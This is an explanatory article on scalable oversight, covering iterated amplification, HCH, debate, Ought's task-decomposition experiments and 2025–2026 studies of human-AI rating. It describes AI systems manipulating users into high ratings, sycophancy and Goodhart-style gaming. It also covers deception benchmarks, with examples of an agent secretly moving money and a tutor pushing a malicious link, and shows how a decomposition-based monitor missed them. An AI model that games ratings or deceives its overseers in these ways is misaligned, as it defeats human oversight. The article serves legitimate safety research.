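# Iterated amplification and distillation for overseeing AI, and the alternative of changing human goals and attitudes

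## Supervising work that people cannot check

Iterated amplification and distillation is a proposed way to train an AI system to do work that no person can judge unaided. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the AI being trained. The AI then learns to give those joint answers by itself, and the cycle repeats with the improved AI. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) introduced the method at the AI company OpenAI, under the name Iterated Amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They tested it on five small algorithmic problems, using a hand-written program in place of the person.

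The method belongs to a field called scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI reliably on work that people cannot judge unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) say such supervision should stay effective after models reach broadly human-level performance, even when a model knows things its supervisors do not or acts to mislead them. Some researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable oversight" can also refer to the separate problem of supervising a very large number of outputs.

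The overseer, H in Christiano and colleagues' notation, is the person from whose decisions the AI learns what counts as good work. The assistant model, X, is the AI being trained, and copies of it also help the overseer.

### Where training signals come from

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model so that its outputs do better by some measure. The labels, demonstrations or scores that supply this measure are the training signal. Machine learning research usually takes the signal as given and studies how to learn from it. But OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that the signal has to come from somewhere, that a model cannot learn a task without one, and that the wrong signal can lead to unintended and sometimes dangerous behaviour.

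Christiano and colleagues distinguish three situations by where the training signal can come from. Sometimes a program can produce it, for instance by counting the score in a game of Go. Where no program can, a person often can, either by doing the task or by judging an attempt at it. For some tasks, neither can. The researchers combine these situations with two common forms of training in a table of six cells, each with an example. In supervised learning, a model sees examples with their correct answers and learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, it acts, receives a score, and learns to act in ways that raise the score.

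| | Automatic check | Human judgement | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervised learning** | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| **Reinforcement learning** | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

"Well" is in quotation marks because nobody has a formula for good driving, though most people can recognise it from the passenger seat. People can't recognise good performance this way for the tasks in the right-hand column. Christiano and colleagues give economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network as further examples. One person cannot do these jobs alone, or take in enough information to judge how well an AI is doing them. Waiting for results is possible in principle, since a city eventually finds out whether its transit system works, but a model would learn very slowly if every data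 point took ten years to arrive.

In 2018, most practical machine learning fell into the cells for image classification and game playing. Researchers were only beginning to explore reinforcement learning from human judgement, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method for the right-hand column. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues listed learning from human feedback, which belongs in the middle column, among the ordinary methods for steering large models. Scalable oversight is the remaining problem of finding methods for the right-hand column.

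### Human feedback and its substitutes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs or pick the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. Training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. A limited number of human judgements can therefore guide a much longer training run, and nobody has to define good driving or a helpful answer in code.

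If people cannot tell good work from bad, developers tend to fall back on something they can measure. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and, in ordinary conditions, a fair guide to whether a system benefits society over the long run. Under heavy optimization it stops being a reliable guide, because the AI may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. They cite this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people make it a target.

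Suppose each possible output has a true benefit B and a measured score S = B + E, where E is the measurement error. Across everyday outputs, E may be small and random, so S tracks B. But training searches for the outputs with the highest S, and an output can score high because of either B or E. If flattering a user is easier than solving the user's problem, much of the improvement in S will come from E. A stronger optimizer searches more widely and finds more outputs that score high because of E, so a measure that works well for a weak model can fail for its successor.

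Raters' verdicts are also a substitute for quality, and they are harmless only as long as the raters notice the errors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that once AI becomes too capable for people to evaluate reliably, their feedback can reward work that merely looks good, such as misleading information or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Their own experiment shows how near that point is for one routine task, checking facts. They took 1,918 sentences from realistic answers by Google's Gemini models and had online participants judge whether each was accurate. Individual participants were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time. An AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%. The participants had no special skill in fact-checking, but people can do the task, since the correct labels came from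 more careful human raters. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it scored 60.5%, while the human majority scored 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. A developer who relied on typical raters alone would have trained on labels that were wrong about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

### Checkable proofs and uncheckable advice

Recent progress has been fastest where nobody has to make such judgements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by "time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length is measured by the time a human expert would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported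 that public models are improving quickly in the skills that matter for AI research, and that these gains are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's original plot showed the length of tasks doubling every four months. The November update adds much longer tasks and still shows exponential growth in some capabilities.

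Models lagged behind on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, Newsroom America reports, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The proposed explanation, also given in the six-cell table, is that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the solution, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The lag may not last, since METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's staff could still tell that the designs were poor, but oversight is harder when designs are good enough that staff can no longer judge them.

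Mathematics has the strictest automatic check. If a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant can check every step, and no referee has to judge whether the argument holds. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key to coordinating an AI slowdown* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, alarmed many in the AI industry in November 2026.

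Even with a proof assistant, a person still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it is the one mathematicians care about. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, treat proof assistants as exact checkers, but note that a formal theorem may not match the informal claim behind it. For a famous conjecture, the statement is short, and the proof needs no human judgement, however long it is.

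Suppose an AI advises a city on which of two transit systems to build. Some of its advice consists of forecasts, which the city could check by waiting a decade. But waiting would not settle whether a line that serves a few isolated districts is worth more than faster trains for many people, how much risk of cost overruns to accept, or how heavily to weigh costs in thirty years against costs now. Christiano and colleagues, who use this example, say explicitly that combining the answers to such questions requires value judgements. A checker would need those judgements as an input, and only people can supply them.

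### Extending the reasoning or changing the person

There are two broad ways to respond when an overseer cannot judge the work. Fixed-goal designs leave what the person wants as it is and help them think further, with tools, assistants or a better division of labour. Iterated amplification is the main example. Goal-changing designs set out to change the person's goals (what they want from a task, including how they weigh competing considerations) or their attitude (how they approach the task, for example with trust, suspicion or care). These designs range from instructions that make raters more suspicious to schemes that aim at what people would want after long reflection. Few authors draw this contrast themselves, and Christiano and colleagues do not.

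The transit case illustrates the difference between goals and attitudes. Two officials may agree exactly on how to weigh cost against coverage and still choose different designs if one accepts an AI's cost estimate and the other assumes it is too low.

An experiment by Bowman and colleagues provides some direct evidence that the first response helps. They gave people difficult multiple-choice questions and a chat assistant that often made mistakes. One set of questions came from specialist exams, and the other was about short stories of about 5,000 words, which were too long to read in the five minutes allowed per question. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without help. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per task and results from four participants on each, after the researchers excluded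 one person per group who had outscored the model without help. It supports the modest claim that people using an unreliable model can do better than the model does alone. Because the questions had known answers, it leaves open whether this would also be true of questions nobody can yet answer.

Changing overseers' goals and attitudes is meant to address problems that improving their reasoning does not fix. Better reasoning does not help much if it serves a confused goal, and an overseer who believes whatever an assistant writes will only be misled more efficiently. The objection is that anyone trying to improve people's goals needs a standard for what counts as an improvement, and that standard is itself a goal that someone has to choose. This approach is also linked to the failure of user satisfaction as a measure, because an AI that is allowed to change what people want can raise its score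 by making them easier to please.

The two designs overlap in practice. Jain and colleagues gave raters different forms of AI help, all meant to improve their accuracy, but each form also shifted the raters' attitude by affecting how far they trusted the help. Showing the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict led to over-reliance, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

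"Fixed" therefore means that a method aims to keep the goal the same, though the goal may still change. In iterated amplification, nobody writes the goal down. Christiano and colleagues have no external measure of a good answer, and say that the objective is implicit in how the human, H, coordinates the copies of X. If H reads one answer about cost and another about coverage and recommends the cheaper design, H has expressed a view on how much coverage is worth. X is supposed to learn the goal from many such choices while it learns to be competent.

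The alternative is to state the goal first, as a reward function, and then train a capable AI to maximize it. People can then inspect the goal, but the problem of substitutes returns, since any formula short enough to write will probably leave something out. Researchers have also tried to infer the goal from what people do, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. For tasks beyond human scale, this requires a model of human thinking good enough to predict what people would prefer if they had fewer cognitive limits. Christiano and colleagues object that such a model would be extremely complex and that no data could identify the right one, because nobody ever observes people's true preferences. Leaving the goal implicit avoids this difficulty, but without a written goal to compare against, a gradual change in how H weighs things, or in how X imitates H, is hard to detect.

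### Debate, recursive reward modelling and weak-to-strong training

Iterated amplification has three close relatives.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI debaters argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. In amplification, independent copies of the AI system X answer the subquestions, whereas training in debate rewards each debater for defending its side. As Bowman and colleagues note, the debater on the wrong side therefore has a reason to present misleading evidence, and the method depends on the opponent exposing it.

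Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, builds on learning from human feedback. People judge a model's work with the help of an assistant that raises points they might miss, and they train the assistant through feedback too. Each round produces a reward model that scores work, whereas the model X in the 2018 amplification experiments learned to reproduce answers.

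In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one, which stands in for a human supervisor who knows less than the AI. Researchers hope the strong model will learn what the labels were meant to convey without copying their mistakes. The supervisor has no helpers, so the method relies on how the model generalizes and does not improve the supervisor's own reasoning.

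## Breaking a question into parts a person can handle

Amplification, by contrast, gives the overseer helpers. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano, lead author of the 2018 paper, explains why an overseer might need them. An AI might back its design for a particle accelerator with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and wait for the consequences, or reject it and permanently give up many of the things the AI could do. With amplification, the overseer can instead decide based on answers to smaller questions.

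### One round of amplification

Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the combined system of the overseer H and several copies of the assistant model X working on a problem together. In their version the system answers questions by delegation, in a set order:

1. H receives a question, Q.
2. H writes a subquestion, Q₁, whose answer would help with Q.
3. A copy of X answers it, which gives A₁ = X(Q₁).
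4. H reads A₁ and writes another subquestion. This continues until H has k answers, where k is a number the designers fix in advance.
5. H reads everything and writes an answer, A, to the original question.

H(…) is what the overseer writes after reading the material in the brackets. Each subquestion is Qᵢ = H(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ₋₁), and the final answer is A = H(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ).

The order of the subquestions matters because one can depend on the answer to another. One test problem in the 2018 paper uses a permutation, a rule that reshuffles 64 items. Suppose Q is where item x ends up after six applications of the rule. H asks where x ends up after three, and a copy of X answers y. H then asks where y ends up after three more, which H could not have asked without the first answer. This gives H the answer to Q without having to trace all six steps.

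The copies of X answer without consulting further copies, so each round splits a question only once. Splitting it more finely requires repeating the cycle.

Before training, the model X answers at random, so Amplify^H(X) is no better than the human H alone. As X improves, H shifts from answering questions towards coordinating X's answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that H might eventually let a very sophisticated X choose the subquestions too. The training questions also have to cover the subquestions H asks, because practice on transit questions alone would help little if H asked about interest rates.

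### Facts and value judgements in the transit example

The paper's fullest example is the choice between transit designs. H could ask which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. Each of these questions splits further. To compare usefulness, the team could forecast how many people will ride each system, which requires measuring current use, correcting for measurement errors, extrapolating the trend and checking capacity at bottlenecks.

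Christiano and colleagues do not label each step as factual or evaluative, but most of them sort fairly easily:

| Part of the comparison | Mainly factual steps | Steps that need a value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Usefulness** | Forecasting ridership and capacity; estimating speeds, waiting times and breakdowns | Deciding which groups' needs matter most, and how reliability compares with coverage |
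| **Cost** | Finding the cost of similar projects; estimating maintenance; checking interest rates | Deciding how much disruption and damage to the landscape should count, and how to weigh costs now against costs later |
| **Risk** | Searching for possible problems and estimating how likely they are | Deciding which risks are acceptable |
| **Overall verdict** | Checking that the answers are consistent | Weighing usefulness, cost and risk against each other |

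The goal enters through the steps in the last column. Some of them come at the end, when H combines the considerations, but others are deep inside the tree. To weigh immediate costs against distant ones, the team needs facts about interest rates and the returns on other uses of the money. It also needs to know how strongly the city prefers benefits now to benefits later, which is a question of values. A copy of X that reports one figure for total cost has already made that judgment for the city.

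H therefore has some control over who makes the value judgements. If H asks only which design is more useful, X decides whose needs count. H can keep that decision by asking separately how well each design serves commuters and people in outlying districts, then weighing the answers. Leaving out a subquestion is also a value judgement, because if H never asks about disruption during construction, H gives it no weight.

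Replacing the value judgements with a factual question about what the person wants may not be safer. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a forum post on Christiano's approach, gives the example of an overseer who splits "What action does the user want me to take?" into a question about what the user's values are and a question about which action is best by those values. Each question looks harmless, but together they produce an action optimized for an approximate model of the user's values, and that model may be wrong. The post classes this decomposition as not corrigible. A corrigible system tries to help the user while keeping the user able to understand and correct what it does, whereas this one just acts on its estimate of the user's values.

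### Chains, trees and budgets

Delegating one layer of subquestions is one way to divide the work. Ought, a research organisation, studied other ways, with people in every role. Its *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* simplifies the problem by assuming that workers are well motivated, have the same background knowledge, and each work for about 15 minutes before leaving for good. In that time a worker can judge whether two sentences imply a third, but cannot work out how to invest $100,000 to do the most social good. Ought wants to know whether enough small contributions, combined in the right way, could answer the investment question.

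Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts with the simplest arrangement, in which one worker receives the question and answers it. This works only for problems that a person can solve in 15 minutes. In a chain, several workers take turns, and each receives the original question x, the number of turns left and the previous worker's partial answer. For three workers the result is

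f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost H goes first, starting with a blank draft and two turns left. A long chain of workers allows much thinking and revising if each worker can read the notes and add to them within one session.

In a tree, a worker can pass subquestions to other workers, who can pass on subquestions of their own. In Ought's example, the top worker has to calculate 351 × 5,019. The worker asks for 300 × 5,019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5,019 and gets 250,950. Finally, the worker asks for the sum of those two numbers and 5,019, and gets 1,761,669. To keep the tree finite, each worker has a budget of calls, gives part of it to each helper and gets back whatever the helper does not use. Amplify^H(X) is a tree with a single layer of helpers, each a copy of X.

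Waiting for helpers is a problem when the workers are real people. If the top worker's 15 minutes kept running while the helpers worked, the whole tree would have to finish within those 15 minutes. But pausing the clock would give the top worker extra time to think. Ought prefers to pause the clock and have a new worker continue from the notes when the answer arrives.

Mistakes are a more serious difficulty, because one worker's bad decision can spoil everything built on it. If each call went wrong independently 1% of the time, and any error ruined the final answer, a tree of 100 calls would succeed only about 37% of the time. One of Ought's remedies is to let later workers improve any part of the tree. When they change an answer, the system flags whatever depended on it for review. Another is a command that lets workers inspect the whole tree, in case each step looks sensible on its own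 but the overall result is wrong. Ought concedes that this may be circular, because understanding a very large computation piece by piece could require the ability that the tree is supposed to provide.

### How much each helper sees

Questions often come with more material than anyone can read in a session, such as a hundred-page design document. An overseer can sometimes split up a question about the document without reading all of it, looking at small parts as needed. In the 2018 experiments, X processed the entire context, while H saw only questions and answers. H could get single facts by asking what the paper calls primitive questions, which always received the correct answer, though a city official would have no such guarantee.

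Ought handles large amounts of information with pointers, which are labels that stand for content without showing it. If a worker asks "What is [300] × [5,019]?", the helper sees "What is #1 × #2?" and can open either label or pass it on unopened. Pointers also let a worker go through a book a few sentences at a time, with each passage ending in a pointer to the next.

Pointers also let helpers share long material, since a message that takes a minute to read can refer to a whole library of text. Ought notes that a chain or tree of workers with pointers can carry out any computation that a computer can, because each worker could perform one step of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. The format therefore doesn't limit what can be computed in principle, but this doesn't show that people could find the right steps for a hard question.

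*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes two kinds of overseer by how much they may read. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may open only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and must pass on everything else unopened.

The limit is this severe for security reasons. Some input, perhaps a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, might turn an overseer against the system, and that overseer could then pass the input on to others. Designers can search for harmful inputs more thoroughly if the set of permitted inputs is small. According to the post, Christiano guesses that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably would not. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ possible two-word phrases.

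If a low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a finite set, designers could record a person's response to each one and replace the person with a lookup table. The scheme can therefore handle only tasks that reduce to steps in such a table. Christiano thinks image recognition might qualify. The claim that a picture shows a cat rests on claims about pointed ears, which rest on claims about the angles between lines, and ultimately on claims about single pixels. But people also rely on knowledge that they can use only when they see a whole task. The low-bandwidth overseer loses that knowledge, which affects how well the goal is preserved over repeated rounds of amplification and distillation.

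According to the post, Christiano's approach relies on low-bandwidth oversight, but much of its intuitive appeal comes from imagining a sensible person who reads everything relevant. Confidence in one version does not justify confidence in the other.

### HCH, an unlimited tree of one person

If the budget is unlimited and every worker is the same person, Ought's tree becomes what Christiano named HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end.

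Write H(Q, M) for the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he can consult machine M. Then HCH is a machine M for which

M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

Amplifying such a machine changes nothing, because its answers are already those of Hugh working with copies of it.

This equation picks out a single machine if Hugh's subquestions always get simpler until he can answer them unaided. His answers to the simplest questions do not depend on M, and they determine the answers at each level above. The definition fails if the subquestions never become that simple. For example, if Hugh forwards every question to M unchanged and repeats the answer, then H(Q, M) = M(Q) for every machine, including one that returns gibberish.

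A commenter on the post, cousin_it, raised the more sinister possibility that an answer could brainwash whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH is not uniquely defined in such cases, and replied that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions. Such an answer would also defeat the purpose of a fixed-goal design, since it would spread by changing what each copy of Hugh wants.

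The same commenter asked what a limited tree could do, with ten levels, ten subquestions per person and one day of thought each. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion copies (1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹), who together do roughly three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could go from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, though he added that most people are less optimistic. The commenter was not persuaded, since a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

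Another reader, Richard Kennaway, objected that HCH would at best return the answer Hugh would have reached alone, only faster. That would be enough for a fixed-goal design, because nobody can wait three million years. HCH also differs from one very long reflection because every copy in the tree starts with the goals Hugh had on the first day, while a person who thought about a question for decades would probably come to care about different things.

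In HCH, each copy answers one question and then disappears. Strong HCH, a later extension, lets Hugh return to a copy he has already consulted, which remembers the exchange, and include pointers to other copies in his messages. A message m to a copy in state s produces a reply and a new state s′. Hugh can continue from s′ or go back to s and ask something else. In Ought's example, a worker asks for the size of an American football field and then adds, "What about a soccer field?" The follow-up makes sense only to a helper who remembers the original question. A worker could also have two copies debate while a third lists their arguments. *Epistemology of HCH*, a forum post on the different uses of the idea, notes that the original version is now called "weak HCH".

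Nobody could run either version of HCH, because both need an endless supply of identical people, perfect imitation and instant answers. Strong HCH also requires restoring a person to an earlier state of mind. Christiano treats HCH as an ideal and defines versions that people could build. One of them is HCHᴾ, where P is a prediction algorithm. HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ itself.

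That is different from P's prediction of what HCH would say. Christiano expects the direct prediction to be more accurate, but there is no way to train a model to make it. *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier version of the text on the explanatory website Arbital, makes this point about a similar design, because nobody can supply feedback from HCH. Iterated amplification avoids the problem because a real person working with the current model can supply the answers to train on. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

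### What Christiano claims for HCH

Christiano calls HCH the best available way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", meaning what a person would conclude with far more thought than anyone can give a question. *Epistemology of HCH* quotes an earlier definition that uses the term "considered judgment". In that definition, a person has a few days, the usual tools such as programming and conversation, and an oracle that gives the person's considered judgment on any other question.

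Christiano does not claim much more than that. He concedes in the 2018 text that HCH has "plenty of problems", and the Arbital version describes it as "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors. He doubts that HCHᴾ would be as capable as the algorithm P that runs it, and is unsure whether it would keep reflecting the person's judgement, even if the person were prudent and wise. A more cautious Hugh, who accepts less from the machine, protects his interests better but gets less done.

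The claim about enlightened judgement is also difficult to check. *Epistemology of HCH* points out that nobody has a sample of enlightened judgement to compare HCH with. People have only intuitions about it, for instance that it should take in many perspectives and should not change without new information. The post also applies to HCH an objection that Joe Collman first made to debate. A person who wants above all to do good might reply to any question with something more valuable than the answer, such as a cure for a disease. Hugh's goals would be intact and his judgement perhaps excellent, but the system would no longer answer questions.

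### Why copies should be easier to coordinate than people

Amplification could work even if HCH is impossible, but it requires that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy does. Christiano and colleagues call this their key assumption. They compare it to organising a team of people, which often works, and give three reasons why copies of a model should be easier to organise.

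The copies do not have to collaborate efficiently. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, a company would be unlikely to pay for the other nine, but X can still learn from their joint answers. The transit breakdown can also be clumsy and repetitive, as long as using the subanswers leads to a better answer. Small gains could then accumulate over many rounds.

Many problems are hard to divide among people working in parallel because one step depends on the result of another, as in the permutation example. Copies of X can instead run one after another, though this takes longer.

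An overseer also should not have to manage the copies' incentives or deal with office politics and conflicting preferences, because training rewards every copy for solving the problem in front of it. This reason is the least secure, since it assumes that training produces the behaviour it rewards. Ought makes the same simplification for people when it assumes well-motivated workers.

Human colleagues with different training can catch some of each other's errors, but ten copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, and the overseer may mistake their agreement for confirmation. Subanswers may also fail to help. A wrong cost estimate can leave H worse off than no estimate, particularly if H cannot check it.

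Christiano and colleagues assume only that each round can improve a little on the last. This is much weaker than the assumption Ought explores, that enough short and mostly context-free tasks could solve any cognitive problem to any standard. Ought thinks it reasonable to expect that this stronger assumption is false, because it would mean that workers who never learn anything for longer than 15 minutes could do work that now takes people years of learning. The weaker assumption still leaves open how soon the improvements stop.

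## Testing whether a task can be broken up

Splitting a question helps with some tasks and hurts with others, so researchers have to test each kind of task separately. Iterated amplification needs a gain from each round, though the gain can be small. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that split a task once or a few times and have people, AI models or both do the parts.

### What a fair test compares

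The test needs questions with known answers. One group answers each question whole, another answers it in parts, and both get the same material and the same total time. Otherwise a gain might come from extra effort rather than from the splitting. If six people spend ten minutes each on the parts, the comparison group should also get an hour. For example, six other people could each spend ten minutes on the whole question and then vote. For AI models, the two methods should get equal computation instead of equal time. If a model makes ten calls to answer the parts, it should also get ten attempts at the whole question, with the most common answer used as its final one.

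For amplification, a developer might use a weaker test, requiring only that copies working on parts of a question do better together than one copy attempting the whole question once. But if ten attempts at the whole question do just as well, breaking it up has not helped.

Small differences between the groups can outweigh the effect. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes two such problems in its own data. Some older, unlabelled ratings were included in the group that worked without AI help, which gave that group 7.26 answers per question on one dataset, against about 3.15 in the assisted groups. Larger panels vote more accurately. If each person is right 60% of the time and people err independently, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. The extra voters reversed the apparent effect of the assistance.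 On another dataset, the software that read the answers rejected 25.8% of unassisted people's answers because of their formatting, but only 0.08% of answers from people working on subtasks. This accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks there.

The tester should also look at how the split version goes wrong. In the earlier transit example, a helper who prices the stations might not know that the line crosses a river, because the split dropped that context. Two helpers might forecast ridership and set fares separately, although each depends on the other. Or the subquestions might cover track, trains and signalling thoroughly but leave out which design the city should build. The tester can help locate the fault by replacing the helpers' answers with correct ones. If the final answer is still wrong, the problem lies in the split or in how the overseer combined the parts.

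### Ought's relays and the move to judging answers

Ought also tried its chains and trees, described earlier, with people. Its *Progress update* (2018) describes two web apps. Mosaic made participants work through a tree of questions and subquestions. Relay dropped that structure so that Ought could see how people would divide the work without it. Neither app supported automation.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which people took short turns at mathematical problems, to get a sense of how hard it is to solve problems through this kind of crowdsourcing. One participant recalled a problem about prime numbers that had an obvious intermediate step, a fast program for checking whether a number is prime. Somebody could write that program in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. This is a good split because the subtask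 has a clear specification and can be done with no other information, but the example doesn't show how often hard problems contain such steps. The same participant said the experiment had changed how they documented their own projects, so that they could pick them up again faster.

Ought kept its early experiments small and used people who knew the research background. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, said the experiments were meant to get feedback on the set-up rather than gather data, because it is easy to do busywork that doesn't help answer the question of interest. The set-up changed from week to week, and the biggest change was from decomposing tasks to decomposing their evaluation.

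Workers can decompose a task to produce an answer together, which an AI could learn to imitate. They can also decompose the evaluation of an existing answer, judging it in parts to produce a score that an AI could learn from. Stuhlmüller compared decomposing a task to amplification with imitation learning, and decomposing an evaluation to amplification with reinforcement learning. Evaluation is also easier for the workers, because they have to find a flaw in an argument but don't have to come up with it.

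Ought later tested the idea on short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Their judgments were enough to tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, because arguments for false claims tended to contain a step that looked implausible on its own. However, participants who never see the review cannot notice when a quotation is accurate but misleading out of context.

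### From book summaries to delegated subtasks

Language models made larger tests possible. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) broke up the task of summarising books, which are too long for a rater to read for every judgement. A model summarises passages, then summarises the summaries, and people give feedback on pieces small enough to check. Summarising can be broken up this way because each passage makes some sense by itself. However, the summary may drop a detail that seems minor in chapter two but turns out to matter in chapter thirty.

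In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) aimed instead to make a model's reasoning more faithful, meaning that the steps it writes down are the ones that actually lead to its answer. Faithfulness matters to an overseer who reads the steps, but it is separate from accuracy, because a model can faithfully set out a mistaken argument.

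The most informative result so far comes from Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and online participants answer them separately. They then had the model divide 191 questions on which it was least confident into subtasks, nearly nine per question on average. The model answered each subtask and stated its confidence. Subtasks with confidence below 0.8 went to a person, who could also correct the others. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

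The results varied greatly by type of question. The table compares the majority answer of people working alone with the answer reached by delegating subtasks, on the 122 questions the researchers kept for testing.

| Type of question | People alone | Delegated subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Facts found by web search (FACTS Search) | 45% | 55% |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Very hard exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0% | 18.2% |
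| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 28.3% | 26.1% |
| Expert-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 50% | 8.3% |
| An assistant with a hidden aim (Hidden Agenda) | 57% | 0% |
| Sabotage during a routine task (SHADE-Arena) | 17% | 0% |
| An assistant defending false claims (Web of Lies) | 100% | 0% |

The gain on factual questions is the best evidence for splitting tasks. Many of these questions require a chain of separate searches, such as finding a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events. People handled almost half of the subtasks, and the combined answers scored higher than those from people alone or the model alone (30%).

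The gain on stories mostly shows that the model reads long stories better than hurried participants do. People received only 0.5% of the story subtasks, and the model scored the same 62.5% without splitting the task. The gain on the hardest exam questions depends on two correct answers.

Breaking up the science questions failed in all but one case because their parts depend on each other. Many required participants to satisfy several expert constraints at once, for instance on a molecule's symmetry and its measured spectrum. The exception was a chemical synthesis that proceeded step by step. On some of the other science questions, the model answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.9 and did not ask for help, but combined the answers into a wrong result. In some logic puzzles, it translated each statement correctly into formal notation but created no subtask for solving the puzzle.

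### Why the deception questions failed

In the last three rows of the table, participants had to say whether an AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. Delegation produced wrong answers to all of these questions, and Xu and colleagues read the subtasks to find out why.

In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model split this into ten subtasks about gardening, including weed removal, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all confidently and passed none to a person. None of the subtasks was about whether the agent was acting suspiciously. In a case involving a false claim, the model did at least check the facts, but the questions it passed to people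 were about sources and alternative motives, not whether the assistant was being deceptive.

The model's subtasks covered the topic of the conversation but not the question it had to answer. Its confidence scores could not reveal this omission because its confidence about the weeds was justified. A person might have split the task better, for example by asking whether the assistant went beyond its stated job in each passage. Xu and colleagues similarly propose instructing the model to generate subtasks about behaviour. The failure is therefore evidence against this way of splitting the task, but another way might still work.

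The samples are also tiny, with at most ten questions from each deception dataset, all chosen because the model was unsure of them. Across all 122 test questions, delegation made no clear difference to individual accuracy, whether the model alone was right or wrong. The experiment compared people working alone with people helped by a model, so it does not separate the effect of splitting the task from the effect of the model's help.

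### Restating the objective

In an October 2026 follow-up, some of the same researchers tried to repair the method. In the new version, which Shi and colleagues call iterative subtask delegation, the model first states the overall objective and then explains how each subtask relates to it. It answers each subtask several times and measures its confidence by how often the answers agree. Unresolved subtasks can be split again, and a person reviews the final answer. The test was much larger, with 3,957 questions from eight datasets on topics such as deception, bias and unsafe actions, and 416 raters across all conditions.

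The collapse on deception did not recur in the second study. On SHADE-Arena, which both studies used, panels of three people were right about 61% of the time without delegation and 71.7% with it. On Liar's Bench, another set of deception questions, the figures were 46.9% and 48.0%. The restated objective may explain the difference between the studies, but the second also used a different model, Google's Gemini, and all the SHADE-Arena transcripts instead of a few that were hard for the model.

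Overall accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 64.5%. It improved by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when different groups of people should get different treatment, but fell slightly on factual questions. It is unclear whether the raters were assigned at random. Those with assistance often took much longer without becoming more accurate, so this is not an equal-time test either.

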